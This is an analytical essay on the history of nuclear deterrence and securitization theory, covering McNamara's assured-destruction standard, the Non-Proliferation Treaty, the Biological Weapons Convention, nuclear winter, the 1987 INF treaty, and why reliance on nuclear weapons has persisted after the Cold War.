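Dulles had not said how much retaliation was enough. Robert McNamara, secretary of defense from 1961 to 1968, inherited a war plan for a single enormous attack, which would have struck China even if China had stayed out of the war. *Casting the atomic canon* (Egeland, Fraise and Taha, 2021), a review of Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels's standard history of nuclear strategy, traces his shift from that plan to a "no-cities" doctrine and then to an open commitment to mutual destruction. The no-cities doctrine meant aiming at Soviet forces and sparing the population if possible. It set no limit on the number of weapons, because every new Soviet missile was another target, and the Air Force used it to ask for more.

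McNamara replaced it with "assured destruction", the ability to destroy an attacker as a functioning society even after absorbing a surprise attack. In 1965 he told Congress that destroying a quarter to a third of the Soviet population and about two-thirds of Soviet industry would be enough. By 1968 the figures had fallen to a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. His staff projected a Soviet population of 247 million for 1972, so the lower standard meant killing between 49 and 62 million people.

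The staff had calculated what different numbers of one-megaton warheads would do. Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's systems analysis office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith published the estimates in a 1971 book, *How Much Is Enough?*

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% |
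| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% |

Soviet industry was concentrated in a limited number of cities, so the damage to it levelled off as warheads were added. Going from 400 to 800 warheads would kill another 22 million people but destroy only one per cent more of industry. McNamara's staff set the standard near the point where extra warheads stopped adding much. They based the shares of population and industry in that standard on the layout of Soviet cities, the price of American missiles and a judgement that this much damage would surely deter anyone, not on evidence about what Soviet leaders would tolerate. The Soviet Union had kept fighting in the Second World War despite losing about 27 million people.

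The standard was most useful to McNamara for refusing requests. Some Air Force generals wanted several thousand Minuteman missiles, and he stopped at 1,000. A standard based on killing tens of millions of people thus limited the arms race. It had less effect on where officers aimed the weapons, since the war plans still assigned most of them to military targets. It also changed the annual debate, because members of Congress could ask whether American forces met the standard and had less occasion to ask whether the country should have one.

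### The emergency becomes routine

In December 1950, during the Korean War, Truman declared a national emergency. The powers it gave the government did not lapse until September 1978. Many nuclear measures similarly began as responses to a crisis and continued as ordinary administration.

**Alert forces.** By 1960 the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers, kept a third of them ready to take off within fifteen minutes, and Kennedy raised the share to half in 1961. From February that year until July 1990, a general was always in the air, aboard an aircraft from which he could direct the nuclear forces if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. Other aircraft patrolled constantly with hydrogen bombs on board until January 1968, when one crashed on the sea ice near Thule, the American base in Greenland. The Air Force then stopped those flights, but the missiles and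 submarines stayed on alert.

Ordinarily an official has to decide that a document is secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, however, information about making atomic weapons was "restricted data" from the moment it existed until somebody released it. The introduction to *The hell bomb*, an early book on the hydrogen bomb, objects that secrecy already went far beyond what was necessary and that citizens could not judge policy without information.

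Nitze's group recommended higher taxes and cuts to other federal spending, and asked Truman to carry out their programme "for as long as necessary". The American stockpile grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 31,000 in 1967. Egeland and colleagues report that the United States was due to spend $634 billion on its nuclear forces between 2021 and 2030. That is more than twice the combined amount for passenger rail and electric vehicles in the Biden administration's eight-year green transition plan.

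In the original theory, a securitizing actor asks permission to break the normal rules, but with nuclear weapons the exceptional measures became routine. Officers made careers in the missile force, companies had contracts to fulfil, and legislators voted on funding every year. Anyone who wanted to keep the existing forces no longer had to show that there was an emergency.

### Lupovici's theory

Deterrence theory mostly deals with when a threat works. The usual conditions are that the defender can inflict serious damage, is willing to do it, and makes both clear to the opponent. Amir Lupovici, a political scientist at Tel Aviv University, thought this left out how governments come to adopt or abandon the strategy. His *Toward a Securitization Theory of Deterrence* (2019) argues that deterrence is itself a securitizing move. A government that relies on deterrence presents some danger as existential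 to legitimize threats, such as burning another country's cities, that would otherwise look criminal.

The government is the securitizing actor, an attack by the adversary is the existential threat, and voters, legislators and allies are the audience. The referent object is the nation, though strategists often left this unstated. *How Deterrence Got Extended* (2026), the abstract of a conference paper, points out that for years experts wrote only of "deterrence" and assumed it meant protecting the homeland. They began to use the term "extended" deterrence, which covers allies, only in the late 1960s, although the practice dated from the mid-1950s.

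A state that adopts nuclear deterrence as an extraordinary measure threatens an opponent with annihilation while, in Lupovici's words (quoted by Lewis-Jones), "also exposing your population to such a threat". Kennedy's quarantine was supposed to reduce the danger to Americans, whereas under nuclear deterrence people must accept a permanent danger to themselves in exchange for protection. They are unlikely to accept it unless the enemy seems worse.

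Leaders still need an enemy after the weapons are in place. A president who explains why the missiles must stay has to say whom they are for, so each restatement of the doctrine describes the adversary again. The adversary's leaders hear both this description and the threat against their country, and can use them to justify weapons of their own. Lupovici's *Securitization, Deterrence, and Extended Deterrence by Denial* (2024) therefore treats deterrence as part of a larger set of securitizing moves by the deterrer, the challenger and third parties, and identifies five linked moves in the Ukraine war. For example, Russian leaders justified the invasion by presenting Ukraine and the West as a threat, and Ukraine answered with a claim of its own to obtain weapons. The Russians then presented direct NATO involvement as a threat in order to deter it.

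Lupovici notes that politicians can also gather support by warning that deterrence itself is under threat. In the 1960 election campaign, Kennedy said that the United States was falling behind the Soviet Union in missiles. He needed to claim only that the threat of retaliation was losing its force, not that an attack was coming. Satellite photographs soon showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles.

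Some critics doubt that securitization theory adds anything here. *Is Security (Securitization) Indeed the Face of Everything?*, published by the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, argues that it is illogical to speak of securitizing something that is already a security problem. On this view, the concept was useful because it explained how matters such as migration came to look like threats to survival. Wertman and Kaunert (2023) hold that leaders also securitize military threats, by presenting them as more severe and more existential than before. The events of 1950 support their view. The Soviet bomb was a military matter from the day of the test, but it took Nitze's argument and the Korean War to make it a reason for tripling the defence budget.

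Lupovici's own work on Israel raises a harder problem. His 2024 INSS article, *Israeli Deterrence and the October 7 Attack*, describes how Israeli governments declared after each round of fighting in Gaza that they had achieved or restored deterrence. They came to believe this, which helped to justify pursuing agreements with Arab states as if Hamas could do little harm. A government that says its deterrent is working confirms that there is an enemy, but it also tells people that the enemy is under control. Hamas is not a nuclear power, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that restating the doctrine of deterrence sustains the idea of an enemy more reliably than it sustains fear of that enemy.

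### Securitization without speeches

Securitization theory began as a theory of speech, but most of what sustains deterrence today is not speech. Lewis-Jones argues that governments now securitize deterrence "silently", through practice. This argument builds on Jef Huysmans's call to study the security act itself, whether or not it involves speech. A submarine crew on patrol acts as though a devastating attack could come on any day, and the officials who order the submarine's replacement twenty years ahead assume that such an attack will still be possible then.

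Other countries can interpret these practices as threats. In *‘All Options Are on the Table’*, a study of whether nuclear threats are legal, Cormier and Hood (2026) include the "tacit threat" underlying the doctrine of deterrence among the ways states threaten each other. They also see an implicit threat when a state enlarges its stockpile.

Silence also protects the policy because, as Hansen noted, a securitization that nobody has to argue for is harder to undo. In practice, critics have to show that ending the patrols would be safe, even though nobody has to show each year that they are still necessary.

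Silent securitization is very hard to disprove. Patrols could continue because shipyards want contracts or because nobody in office wants the blame for ending them. If an analyst treats every existing weapon as proof of securitization, the claim can't be tested. It helps to look at what officials say when something interrupts the routine. If they immediately speak of survival, the old claim probably still held. Something like this happened after Russia took Crimea in 2014. Political Reflection Magazine's *Nuclear Weapons and Putin’s War* (2023) describes a new Western story of "a return to geopolitics", in which nuclear weapons regained their value and Russia became NATO's primary threat again after two decades of the war on terror. But governments might have reacted to the seizure of Crimea in the same way without any older claim to fall back on.

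### How the doctrine absorbed the case for humanity

Supporters of international control had argued that states had to accept joint restraint because a large nuclear war would ruin everyone, with no defence and no winner. Strategists of deterrence accepted these premises but not the conclusion. They argued that nobody would start a war that nobody could win, as long as each side could be sure of being hit in return. Churchill expressed the same idea in the House of Commons in March 1955, when he suggested that "safety will be the sturdy child of terror ...".

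Deterrence made it harder for opponents of nuclear weapons to argue from the weapons' destructiveness. When a physician described what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, a strategist could take the description as a reason the threat would work. Such evidence might have persuaded a government that denied the danger, but it had little effect on one that relied on it. Deterrence also made some forms of protection dangerous. If Americans built shelters and missile defences, Soviet leaders might fear that the United States was preparing to strike first, and build more missiles in response. Egeland and colleagues cite Freedman and Michaels's observation that accepting a balance of terror became a liberal cause in the 1960s. Opponents of the arms race could use the idea to argue against more weapons.

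The reasoning behind deterrence was persuasive partly because a government could act on it alone, without the inspections that had divided Washington and Moscow in 1946. It also did not depend on trust or on a change in anyone's character, since a hostile leader could be expected to fear for his own cities. Brodie admitted that this might fail with "madmen rulers", but hoped that their generals would still see that aggression would now bring heavy losses. Deterrence also gave officials a position between two camps that thought each other reckless. Jeffrey Knopf, whom Egeland and colleagues cite, calls it a "centrist compromise" between people who wanted to disarm and people who wanted to be able to fight a nuclear war.

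Deudney makes a similar division in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*. The "repair" school treats the bomb as one more weapon that states should prepare to use, while the "revolution" school holds that survival requires a different world order. Deterrence belongs to the "reform" school, which changes military policy and adds some diplomacy but keeps states independent, with no authority above them. Scholars often call the adoption of deterrence "the nuclear revolution", which Deudney thinks makes a moderate reform sound much larger than it was.

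Deterrence prevailed for reasons beyond its persuasiveness on paper. Egeland and colleagues ask historians to read strategic writing as political action, and they recall Stephen Walt's 1987 remark that the armed forces, arms contractors and defence think tanks had the greatest stake in the debate and the greatest power to shape it. Deterrence also had a weakness that its supporters never fully removed. Once both sides could retaliate, carrying out the threat would mean suicide. According to Freedman and Michaels, stability came to depend on the possibility that events would get out of hand or that people would act irrationally. That is an odd basis for a theory in which leaders weigh gains and losses.

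### Is mutual vulnerability a form of shared survival?

Mutual vulnerability resembles the humanity framing in some ways. Each superpower had a reason to want the other to feel secure, because a government that feared losing its missiles might fire them first. Each also needed the other's leaders to be well informed and in control of their forces. Enemies do not usually have such an interest in each other's sense of security. Mutual vulnerability also gave the two governments a common language for later discussions of limits on their weapons.

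But the doctrine did not make humankind the referent object. McNamara judged whether American forces were adequate by how much of the Soviet population and industry they could destroy, so deaths in countries outside the war, such as India or Brazil, did not affect the judgment. The American and Soviet populations shared a danger, and each government protected its own people by threatening the other's.

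The United States seems to have accepted shared vulnerability because its leaders believed escape was impossible, rather than because they valued it for its own sake. Their commitment weakened when they thought they saw a way out. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for defences that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and in 2002 the United States left the treaty that restricted missile defences so that it could build some. Reagan's offer to share the technology complicates this interpretation, and some American strategists opposed both decisions because they thought vulnerability kept the peace.

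The two framings differ most clearly on nuclear winter. If smoke from an attacker's own bombs would ruin its harvests, the attack would be suicidal even if the victim never retaliated. Retaliation would add little to the attacker's punishment but would kill many more people, including in countries outside the conflict. A government that aimed to ensure humankind's survival would therefore have a strong reason to cut its arsenal below the level that could cause a nuclear winter, whatever its rival did, while a government that followed the doctrine of assured destruction would have one more reason to expect that nobody would attack.

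## When has the humanity-centred framing succeeded?

Testing an explanation of failure requires some successes for comparison. Among weapons issues, Sears counts nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and nuclear winter as successes. Uchaev and Kvartalnov hold that every attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons has failed so far. They disagree partly because Sears treats proliferation and nuclear winter as separate cases from international control and prohibition, so governments could succeed on these narrower issues while keeping their nuclear weapons.

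That is a legitimate way to count successes, but it could easily pick out the issues on which the great powers gave up little by showing restraint. A treaty's wording doesn't show whether this happened, since diplomats can mention mankind without conceding anything. It helps more to ask what each government gave up and how much that government had wanted it beforehand.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

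In March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with fifteen to twenty-five nuclear powers. In a television address that July he said this would increase both the chance of accidental war and the need for the great powers to step into what would otherwise be local conflicts. An accidental war could endanger everyone, but only governments with worldwide commitments worried about being drawn into local conflicts.

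The preamble to the Non-Proliferation Treaty begins with "the devastation that would be visited upon all mankind by a nuclear war". The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 59 other countries signed the treaty on 1 July 1968. *Post-War Efforts to Control the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a thesis on the treaty's history, describes it as the culmination of a decade of debate, intended mainly to keep the weapons from states that did not have them. Those states promised not to acquire any and to accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear plants. The states that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 promised not to hand any over, to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

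The superpowers had their own reasons to want the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964, a committee that President Johnson had appointed warned that American diplomatic and military influence would decline as more countries got the bomb. Soviet leaders worried most about West Germany getting it. Published State Department records show that, after the treaty was signed, U.S. officials were still debating how hard to press West Germany to join.

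The United States did make one concession to get the treaty, dropping a plan for a NATO fleet whose mixed-nationality crews would have operated nuclear missiles. Moscow saw the fleet as a way of giving West Germany some control over nuclear weapons. But few allies had wanted it, and American officers had seen little military need for it. Countries such as Sweden, which had done serious work towards its own bomb, gave up more, but they were not great powers, so their restraint matters little in Sears's theory.

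Buzan and Wæver saw two motives behind the treaty, fear for the world and the wish to preserve a privilege. These motives conflicted over disarmament, and the superpowers did very little to disarm for almost two decades. The Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled between 1968 and its peak of about 40,000 warheads in 1986. The treaty also did not limit the American president's authority to launch nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Proliferation Through Critical Security Studies* (Willis 2013) begins with McNamara's 2005 complaint that a president needs an act of Congress to declare war but only twenty minutes' deliberation to launch a nuclear holocaust.

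The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. It is hard to say how many the treaty stopped, because Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection and other governments found the weapons too expensive. Although the parties agreed on behalf of all mankind, each kept the right to put its own survival first. Any country can withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests", a clause North Korea used in 2003.

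Fear of proliferation can also serve a national securitization. In 2002 and 2003 the American government cited Iraq's supposed nuclear programme as a reason to invade. It located the danger in who might get the bomb and left its own thousands of warheads out of the argument.

### Renouncing biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological warfare. He warned that the weapons might cause global epidemics and harm future generations, and that mankind already carried "too many of the seeds of its own destruction". Few American presidents have come closer to a pure humanity securitization, in which the weapon itself is the threat and restraint is the remedy. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons "for the sake of all mankind". Nixon sent it to the Senate that August, saying it would improve the security of both the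 United States and the world community and turn biology to "the service of mankind" (Byron 2012, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, for the Nixon Foundation).

The declassified documents in Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001) suggest more ordinary motives. In April 1969 Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review because he expected criticism of the programmes, made worse by the Vietnam War. Nixon's science advisers recommended that he renounce offensive biological weapons and destroy the stocks. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of national security adviser Henry Kissinger, sent Kissinger studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of limited use. Laird wanted to keep only defensive research, and State Department staff advised their secretary to support him. The day after announcing the decision,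 Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved this.

With both departments in favour, the decision required no great change in thinking. Germs work slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the army that spreads them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons for retaliation. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Meselson also pointed out that a country with a large nuclear arsenal had nothing to gain from pioneering a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. Giving up biological weapons protected the American lead, much as limiting proliferation did.

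Cross and Carus argue in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* that governments readily ban weapons that seem useless, especially if they gain diplomatic credit by doing so, and that this explains the rarity of biological weapons better than any taboo. They count only about two dozen countries with organized programmes since 1900, most with fewer than 100 staff and no effective weapon. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War were the only large-scale use.

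On the day he renounced biological weapons, Nixon repeated the promise not to use lethal chemical weapons first but kept the stockpile for retaliation, because the armed forces valued chemical weapons more than biological ones. Both kinds of weapon are indiscriminate, so horror alone is unlikely to explain why he treated them differently.

Not all officers thought biological weapons were useless. In 1964 a retired head of the American programme claimed that spreading brucellosis, a bacterial disease, over the Soviet Union could stop an attack on Western Europe. Cross and Carus themselves report that only the United States and the Soviet Union learned to spread germs on a large scale. The weapons' "low military value" was therefore partly a judgement, and Meselson and the science advisers had to argue for it. They persuaded the national security bureaucracy with arguments about security, and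 Nixon added the appeal to mankind when he addressed the public.

The American approach to verification also suggests that the United States saw little at stake. The convention, which took effect in 1975, provides for no inspections. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto. Baruch and Nitze's group had both rejected such terms for atomic weapons. The Nixon administration accepted them for biological weapons, presumably because it expected to lose little if the other side cheated. In 2001 the United States rejected a protocol that would have added monitoring, because officials doubted that it could verify compliance and wanted to protect defensive research and companies' confidential information.

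### Belfield's objection

The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 but violated it over the following years by building a network of laboratories and factories, much of it behind a civilian front organization called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, according to Cross and Carus, and is the main exception to their account of small, ineffective programmes. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. American intelligence badly underestimated the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up.

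In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield objects to counting the convention as a success because of this programme. Belfield adds that it was the only biological programme whose capacity came close to that of nuclear weapons. Cross and Carus report that the number of active programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the convention had come into force, which strengthens the objection.

Sears's theory can explain the Soviet programme as a predicted failure. Success requires both great powers to adopt the humanity framing, and in Moscow only the diplomats did. Wampler lists reasons for Soviet leaders to suspect that the United States had never stopped its own programme. Nixon's order allowed research on offensive techniques if defence required it, and the CIA kept a small secret stock that included anthrax and botulism germs, in violation of the ban. Fear of the other side outweighed fear of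 the weapon, as Sears would expect. Soviet scientists who wanted money for molecular biology also had reason to promise military results, which fits his second variable.

This reply leaves Sears with no success among his three main cases. It is also only partly true, because American conduct cannot have started the Soviet biological programme, which was already decades old by 1972.

Another reply would be to grade the result rather than call it a success or a failure. The United States destroyed its military stockpile and closed its offensive programme, which is more than any great power did about the atomic bomb in 1946. Yeltsin's admission also mattered partly because the convention had made the Soviet programme illegal. The number of suspected programmes has since fallen. In April 2025 the American government listed only Russia and North Korea as having offensive programmes, and raised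 concerns about Iran and China.

Cross and Carus would credit low utility for that decline. They argue that if the norm against the weapons were holding governments back, one would expect more programmes as it came under increasing challenge, but there has been no matching rise. The argument is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. By their own account, weapons research looks almost identical to civilian science and intelligence agencies have repeatedly been wrong, so the counts may miss the programmes that would refute their argument. They also accept that the norm has some force, since nearly every government with a programme has hidden it.

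The convention allows a cleaner comparison than either reply. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the same text, with the same appeal to mankind, in the same year. The United States put a low value on the weapon and gave it up, while the Soviet Union put a high value on it and kept building it after signing.

### Nuclear winter

The idea of nuclear winter came from outside government and extended the danger of nuclear war to people far from any battlefield. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan described it in *Parade*, an American Sunday newspaper supplement. Two months later he and four colleagues published their calculations in *Science*. They calculated that the sun would heat smoke from burning cities and forests until it rose too high for rain to wash it out, and that darkness and cold would spread far beyond the countries at war. In their main scenario, a war of 5,000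 megatons, temperatures inland fell to between −15 and −25 °C. An attack of only 100 megatons on cities could have a similar effect. In a companion paper, biologists did not rule out human extinction.

Because of the risk of nuclear winter, Sagan proposed that both superpowers cut their arsenals from many thousands of warheads each to below the level at which a catastrophe might begin, very roughly 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads. This gave the humanity-centred response a numerical target.

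The Reagan administration accepted that nuclear winter might be a real danger but rejected the remedy. In March 1985 the Pentagon reported to Congress that the possibility of nuclear winter strengthened the case for deterrence and missile defence. Reagan had mentioned nuclear winter in an interview the month before and compared it to the year without a summer that followed a volcanic eruption in the nineteenth century. In a 2001 article, the historian Lawrence Badash described the administration as hostile to the strategy the findings seemed to demand, which is why Sagan took the argument to the public. The finding became a political liability when newer models produced milder results. In 1986 two climate scientists, Stanley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, wrote that the worst predictions now had a vanishingly low probability.

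Soviet scientists ran their own models and reached similar conclusions, which Soviet officials readily quoted to argue against American weapons. There is some evidence that the warning also reached the Soviet leadership. In 2000 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, told an interviewer that the knowledge of nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus" to act. He was speaking fifteen years later, and his reputation rested on ending the arms race, so his recollection deserves the same caution as Gromyko's memory of Stalin. In November 1985 Gorbachev and Reagan jointly stated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but deterrence strategists had believed this for decades.

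No treaty of the period based its limits on how much smoke a war would produce. The idea of nuclear winter may have had its lasting influence on climate politics instead. According to the article *Second Only to Nuclear War*, scientists at a 1988 conference in Toronto helped provoke political action on climate change by drawing on images of human extinction that they had developed in the disputes over nuclear winter and the ozone layer.

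Researchers returned to the question of nuclear winter in the 2000s with better climate models. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a review of that work, reports that cooling would begin within weeks, peak two to three years after the war and affect both hemispheres. A team at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, disputed the severity of the cooling in 2018. In its simulation of a war between India and Pakistan, little of the smoke rose high enough to stay aloft for years. Ross (2025), in the *Arms Control Today* article *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided.

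The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) is an independent assessment that Congress ordered in 2021. Its committee traced the effects of nuclear war from the explosions to fires, smoke, climate, ecosystems and society, leaving out radioactive fallout, and found major gaps in the data at every stage. Because the uncertainties compound, the National Academies concluded that nobody can give precise consequences for any particular war. For example, if each of five steps could be twice or half the best estimate, the highest possible result would be about a thousand times the lowest, although such extremes are unlikely unless all the errors point the same way. The committee advised concentrating on the range of possible outcomes instead of the extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

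Extreme cases are hard to dismiss when the aim is to protect humankind. The Loop's *Nuclear deterrence or nuclear collapse?* argues that even an unlikely catastrophe deserves a political response if it could end civilization, and asks how much uncertainty about humanity's survival we are willing to accept. Brodie used the same reasoning to defend deterrence in 1946. If a small chance of retaliation should restrain Moscow, a small chance of ruining the climate should restrain Washington too, but the Pentagon did not apply the argument to its own arsenal.

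### Has a great power given up something it valued?

If success is judged by sacrifice, the 1987 treaty in the last row of the table is a stronger example than any of the three cases Sears counts as successes. It followed closely on the nuclear winter debate.

| Case | What the great powers gave up | How much they had valued it | National reasons for doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The option of giving bombs to allies | Little | It preserved their lead |
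| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | The United States closed its offensive programme; the Soviet Union expanded its own | Little in Washington, a great deal in Moscow | Nuclear weapons could do the job |
| Nuclear winter, from 1983 | No weapons on this ground alone | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | A good deal, especially in Moscow | American missiles in Europe threatened Soviet command posts |

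The best evidence that a humanity framing had real effects comes from Gorbachev's first years in power. On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons. Gorbachev maintained the halt for more than eighteen months, although the United States kept testing. He let American scientists from a private organization set up instruments near the Soviet test site. He also told his party that human survival came before class struggle, a striking claim from the leader of one of the two ideological camps.

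Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 intermediate- and shorter-range missiles and the United States destroyed 846, and each let the other's inspectors check. The Soviet Union had deployed hundreds of its newest intermediate-range missiles since the 1970s and had refused to give them up. Soviet governments since Stalin had also treated foreign inspectors as spies.

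National interest explains a good part of this. American missiles in West Germany could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, and the treaty removed them. The Soviet economy was in trouble, and Gorbachev wanted a calmer world in which to reform it. The missiles also carried only a small share of the two countries' warheads. A realist would add that declining powers often cut their commitments.

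Soviet decline alone does not explain the timing. Gorbachev's predecessors had faced much the same economy and the same American missiles, and in November 1983 they had walked out of the arms talks. The change came within months of a new leader taking office, as one would expect if leaders' beliefs matter, as Sears held. American policy had changed much less when new presidents took office. Gorbachev's beliefs are better documented than Kennedy's or Khrushchev's because he made sacrifices for some of them, above all by halting nuclear tests without getting anything in return from the United States.

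Gorbachev's commitment to disarmament had limits. In October 1986 he and Reagan met at Reykjavik and came close to agreeing to eliminate their nuclear weapons. As far as anyone can tell, both sincerely wanted to free the world from the bomb, but the talks broke down over a missile defence system that did not exist. Gorbachev insisted that research on it stay in the laboratory, and Reagan refused. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme also continued throughout Gorbachev's years in office.

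## Why has reliance on nuclear weapons outlasted the Cold War?

The Soviet Union ceased to exist on 26 December 1991. In 1994 the American and Russian presidents agreed to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries. The world's stockpile shrank from a peak of about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,300 by 2025 (Kause, Fischer et al., 2026, *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*). But none of the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear powers gave up its arsenal, and the United States and Russia kept hundreds of missiles ready to fire within minutes. Pakistan and North Korea tested their first bombs after the Cold War.

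Great power rivalry may explain why the national framing won, but it does not easily explain why that framing survived the 1990s, when the rivalry had faded. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work to address this problem. It examines how societies adopt a technology that endangers their existence and then cannot easily give it up. It offers two explanations, one based on timing and the other on how people treat rare disasters.

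### Cheap to stop, then costly to stop

The first explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, named after the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, a society can change course easily, but people disagree about how much harm the technology will do. By the time they agree, they have built institutions and careers around it, and changing course has become difficult.

In 1945 and 1946 people disagreed about whether the bomb endangered humanity's future and whether it called for extraordinary measures. The scientists who raised the alarm could not yet prove their case. The bombs of 1945 could destroy a city, but a threat to civilization became much easier to believe after the first hydrogen bomb test in 1952, and the nuclear winter calculations appeared only in 1983. By then the superpowers owned more than 50,000 warheads.

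*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) helps to explain why a nuclear arsenal is hard to give up. It treats a nuclear weapons complex as a large system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, including know-how that engineers gain through practice and cannot fully write down. To disarm permanently, a government would have to dismantle this system as well as its warheads. Disarmament is also hard for American presidents because more than thirty allies rely on the promise of American nuclear protection.

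The dilemma explains why governments kept nuclear weapons better than it explains why they built them. Stopping would have been easier in 1946, when few factories and careers depended on the bomb, but no single government could have stopped development everywhere, and Stalin's crash programme was already under way. Entrenchment also does not always keep weapons in place. The United States had a large chemical arsenal with its own factories and specialists, and in 2023 it finished destroying the stockpile after more than three decades of work.

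### The tragedy of the uncommons

The article's second explanation is the "tragedy of the uncommons", a play on the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains by adding animals. The nuclear problem arises because catastrophe is rare. Many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars less frequent but far more destructive. In an ordinary year they see the benefit and not the catastrophe, and few people now alive have experienced a nuclear attack.

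Today's citizens and leaders enjoy whatever peace deterrence brings, while most of the expected harm falls on other countries, other species and later generations, who have no say in the decision. Deterrence may therefore be a good gamble for the people who choose it. Each generation inherits the same choice and can make the same calculation, without being foolish or malicious, until the war comes.

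The article applies the same reasoning to climate engineering and, more tentatively, to artificial intelligence. Governments could cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but if a war or pandemic interrupted the spraying, temperatures could rise sharply. Because an interruption would be unlikely in any given year, governments might feel free to keep emitting greenhouse gases.

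This explanation requires only that people believe deterrence prevents wars. If they doubted this, the present generation would no longer see a benefit to weigh against the risk. But the article also depends on a stronger claim, that deterrence will fail if governments rely on it forever.

### One per cent a year

If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding war for *n* years would be 0.99ⁿ. The 1 per cent figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true one. The chance of war would be about 8 per cent over an eight-year presidency and about 95 per cent over three centuries. A president could therefore expect to leave office before a war happened, even though a country that kept relying on nuclear weapons for three hundred years should expect one. Davis and Erästö (2026), who write on disarmament for the Rethinking Security network, credit the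 engineer Martin Hellman with the general point that small yearly risks compound into near-certainty.

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is consistent with quite different levels of annual risk. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about 44 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it would have been about 92 per cent. At 5 per cent it would have been under 2 per cent, so a constant risk that high is hard to believe.

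The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year and that surviving one year has no effect on the next, but the danger is concentrated in crises and wars. Lewis-Jones cites a war game of a US-China conflict over Taiwan in which three of fifteen rounds ended in a large-scale nuclear exchange. A game cannot measure real odds, but this one suggests how quickly the risk could rise once such a war had started.

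Variation in the risk of nuclear war from year to year makes little difference over the long run, but a large difference to individual leaders. If the risk is 0.2 per cent in each of nine quiet years and 8.2 per cent in a dangerous tenth year, and this pattern repeats, the average is still 1 per cent a year and the chance of war over three centuries is still about 95 per cent. A president who serves eight quiet years faces a total risk of under 2 per cent, while one whose eight years include a dangerous one faces more than 9 per cent.

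The conclusion changes if the risk falls over time. If the yearly chance of war started at 1 per cent and halved every twenty-five years, the total chance would never exceed about 31 per cent, however long the weapons remained. Uncertainty about the rate also matters. If the true rate were constant and equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of war over three centuries would be about 60 per cent.

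Disaster is therefore close to certain only if the yearly risk never falls towards zero. Supporters of deterrence can reply that governments know how to reduce the risk with hotlines, inspections and safer weapons. But the reductions would have to continue for centuries, under leaders nobody can choose in advance. Since 2001 the United States and Russia have instead abandoned several arms control agreements.

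### Worry without action

Surveys give some support to the idea that people neglect rare disasters. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, Fiske (1986) reviewed more than fifty studies, most of them American. On average, people in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. The Pittsburgh estimate is equivalent to a 1 per cent yearly risk over forty years. By 1983 about 70 per cent of Americans rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor, up from about 40 per cent in the 1950s. Fiske concluded that people were in effect giving themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet they seldom worried about it, and most took no action, not even signing a petition.

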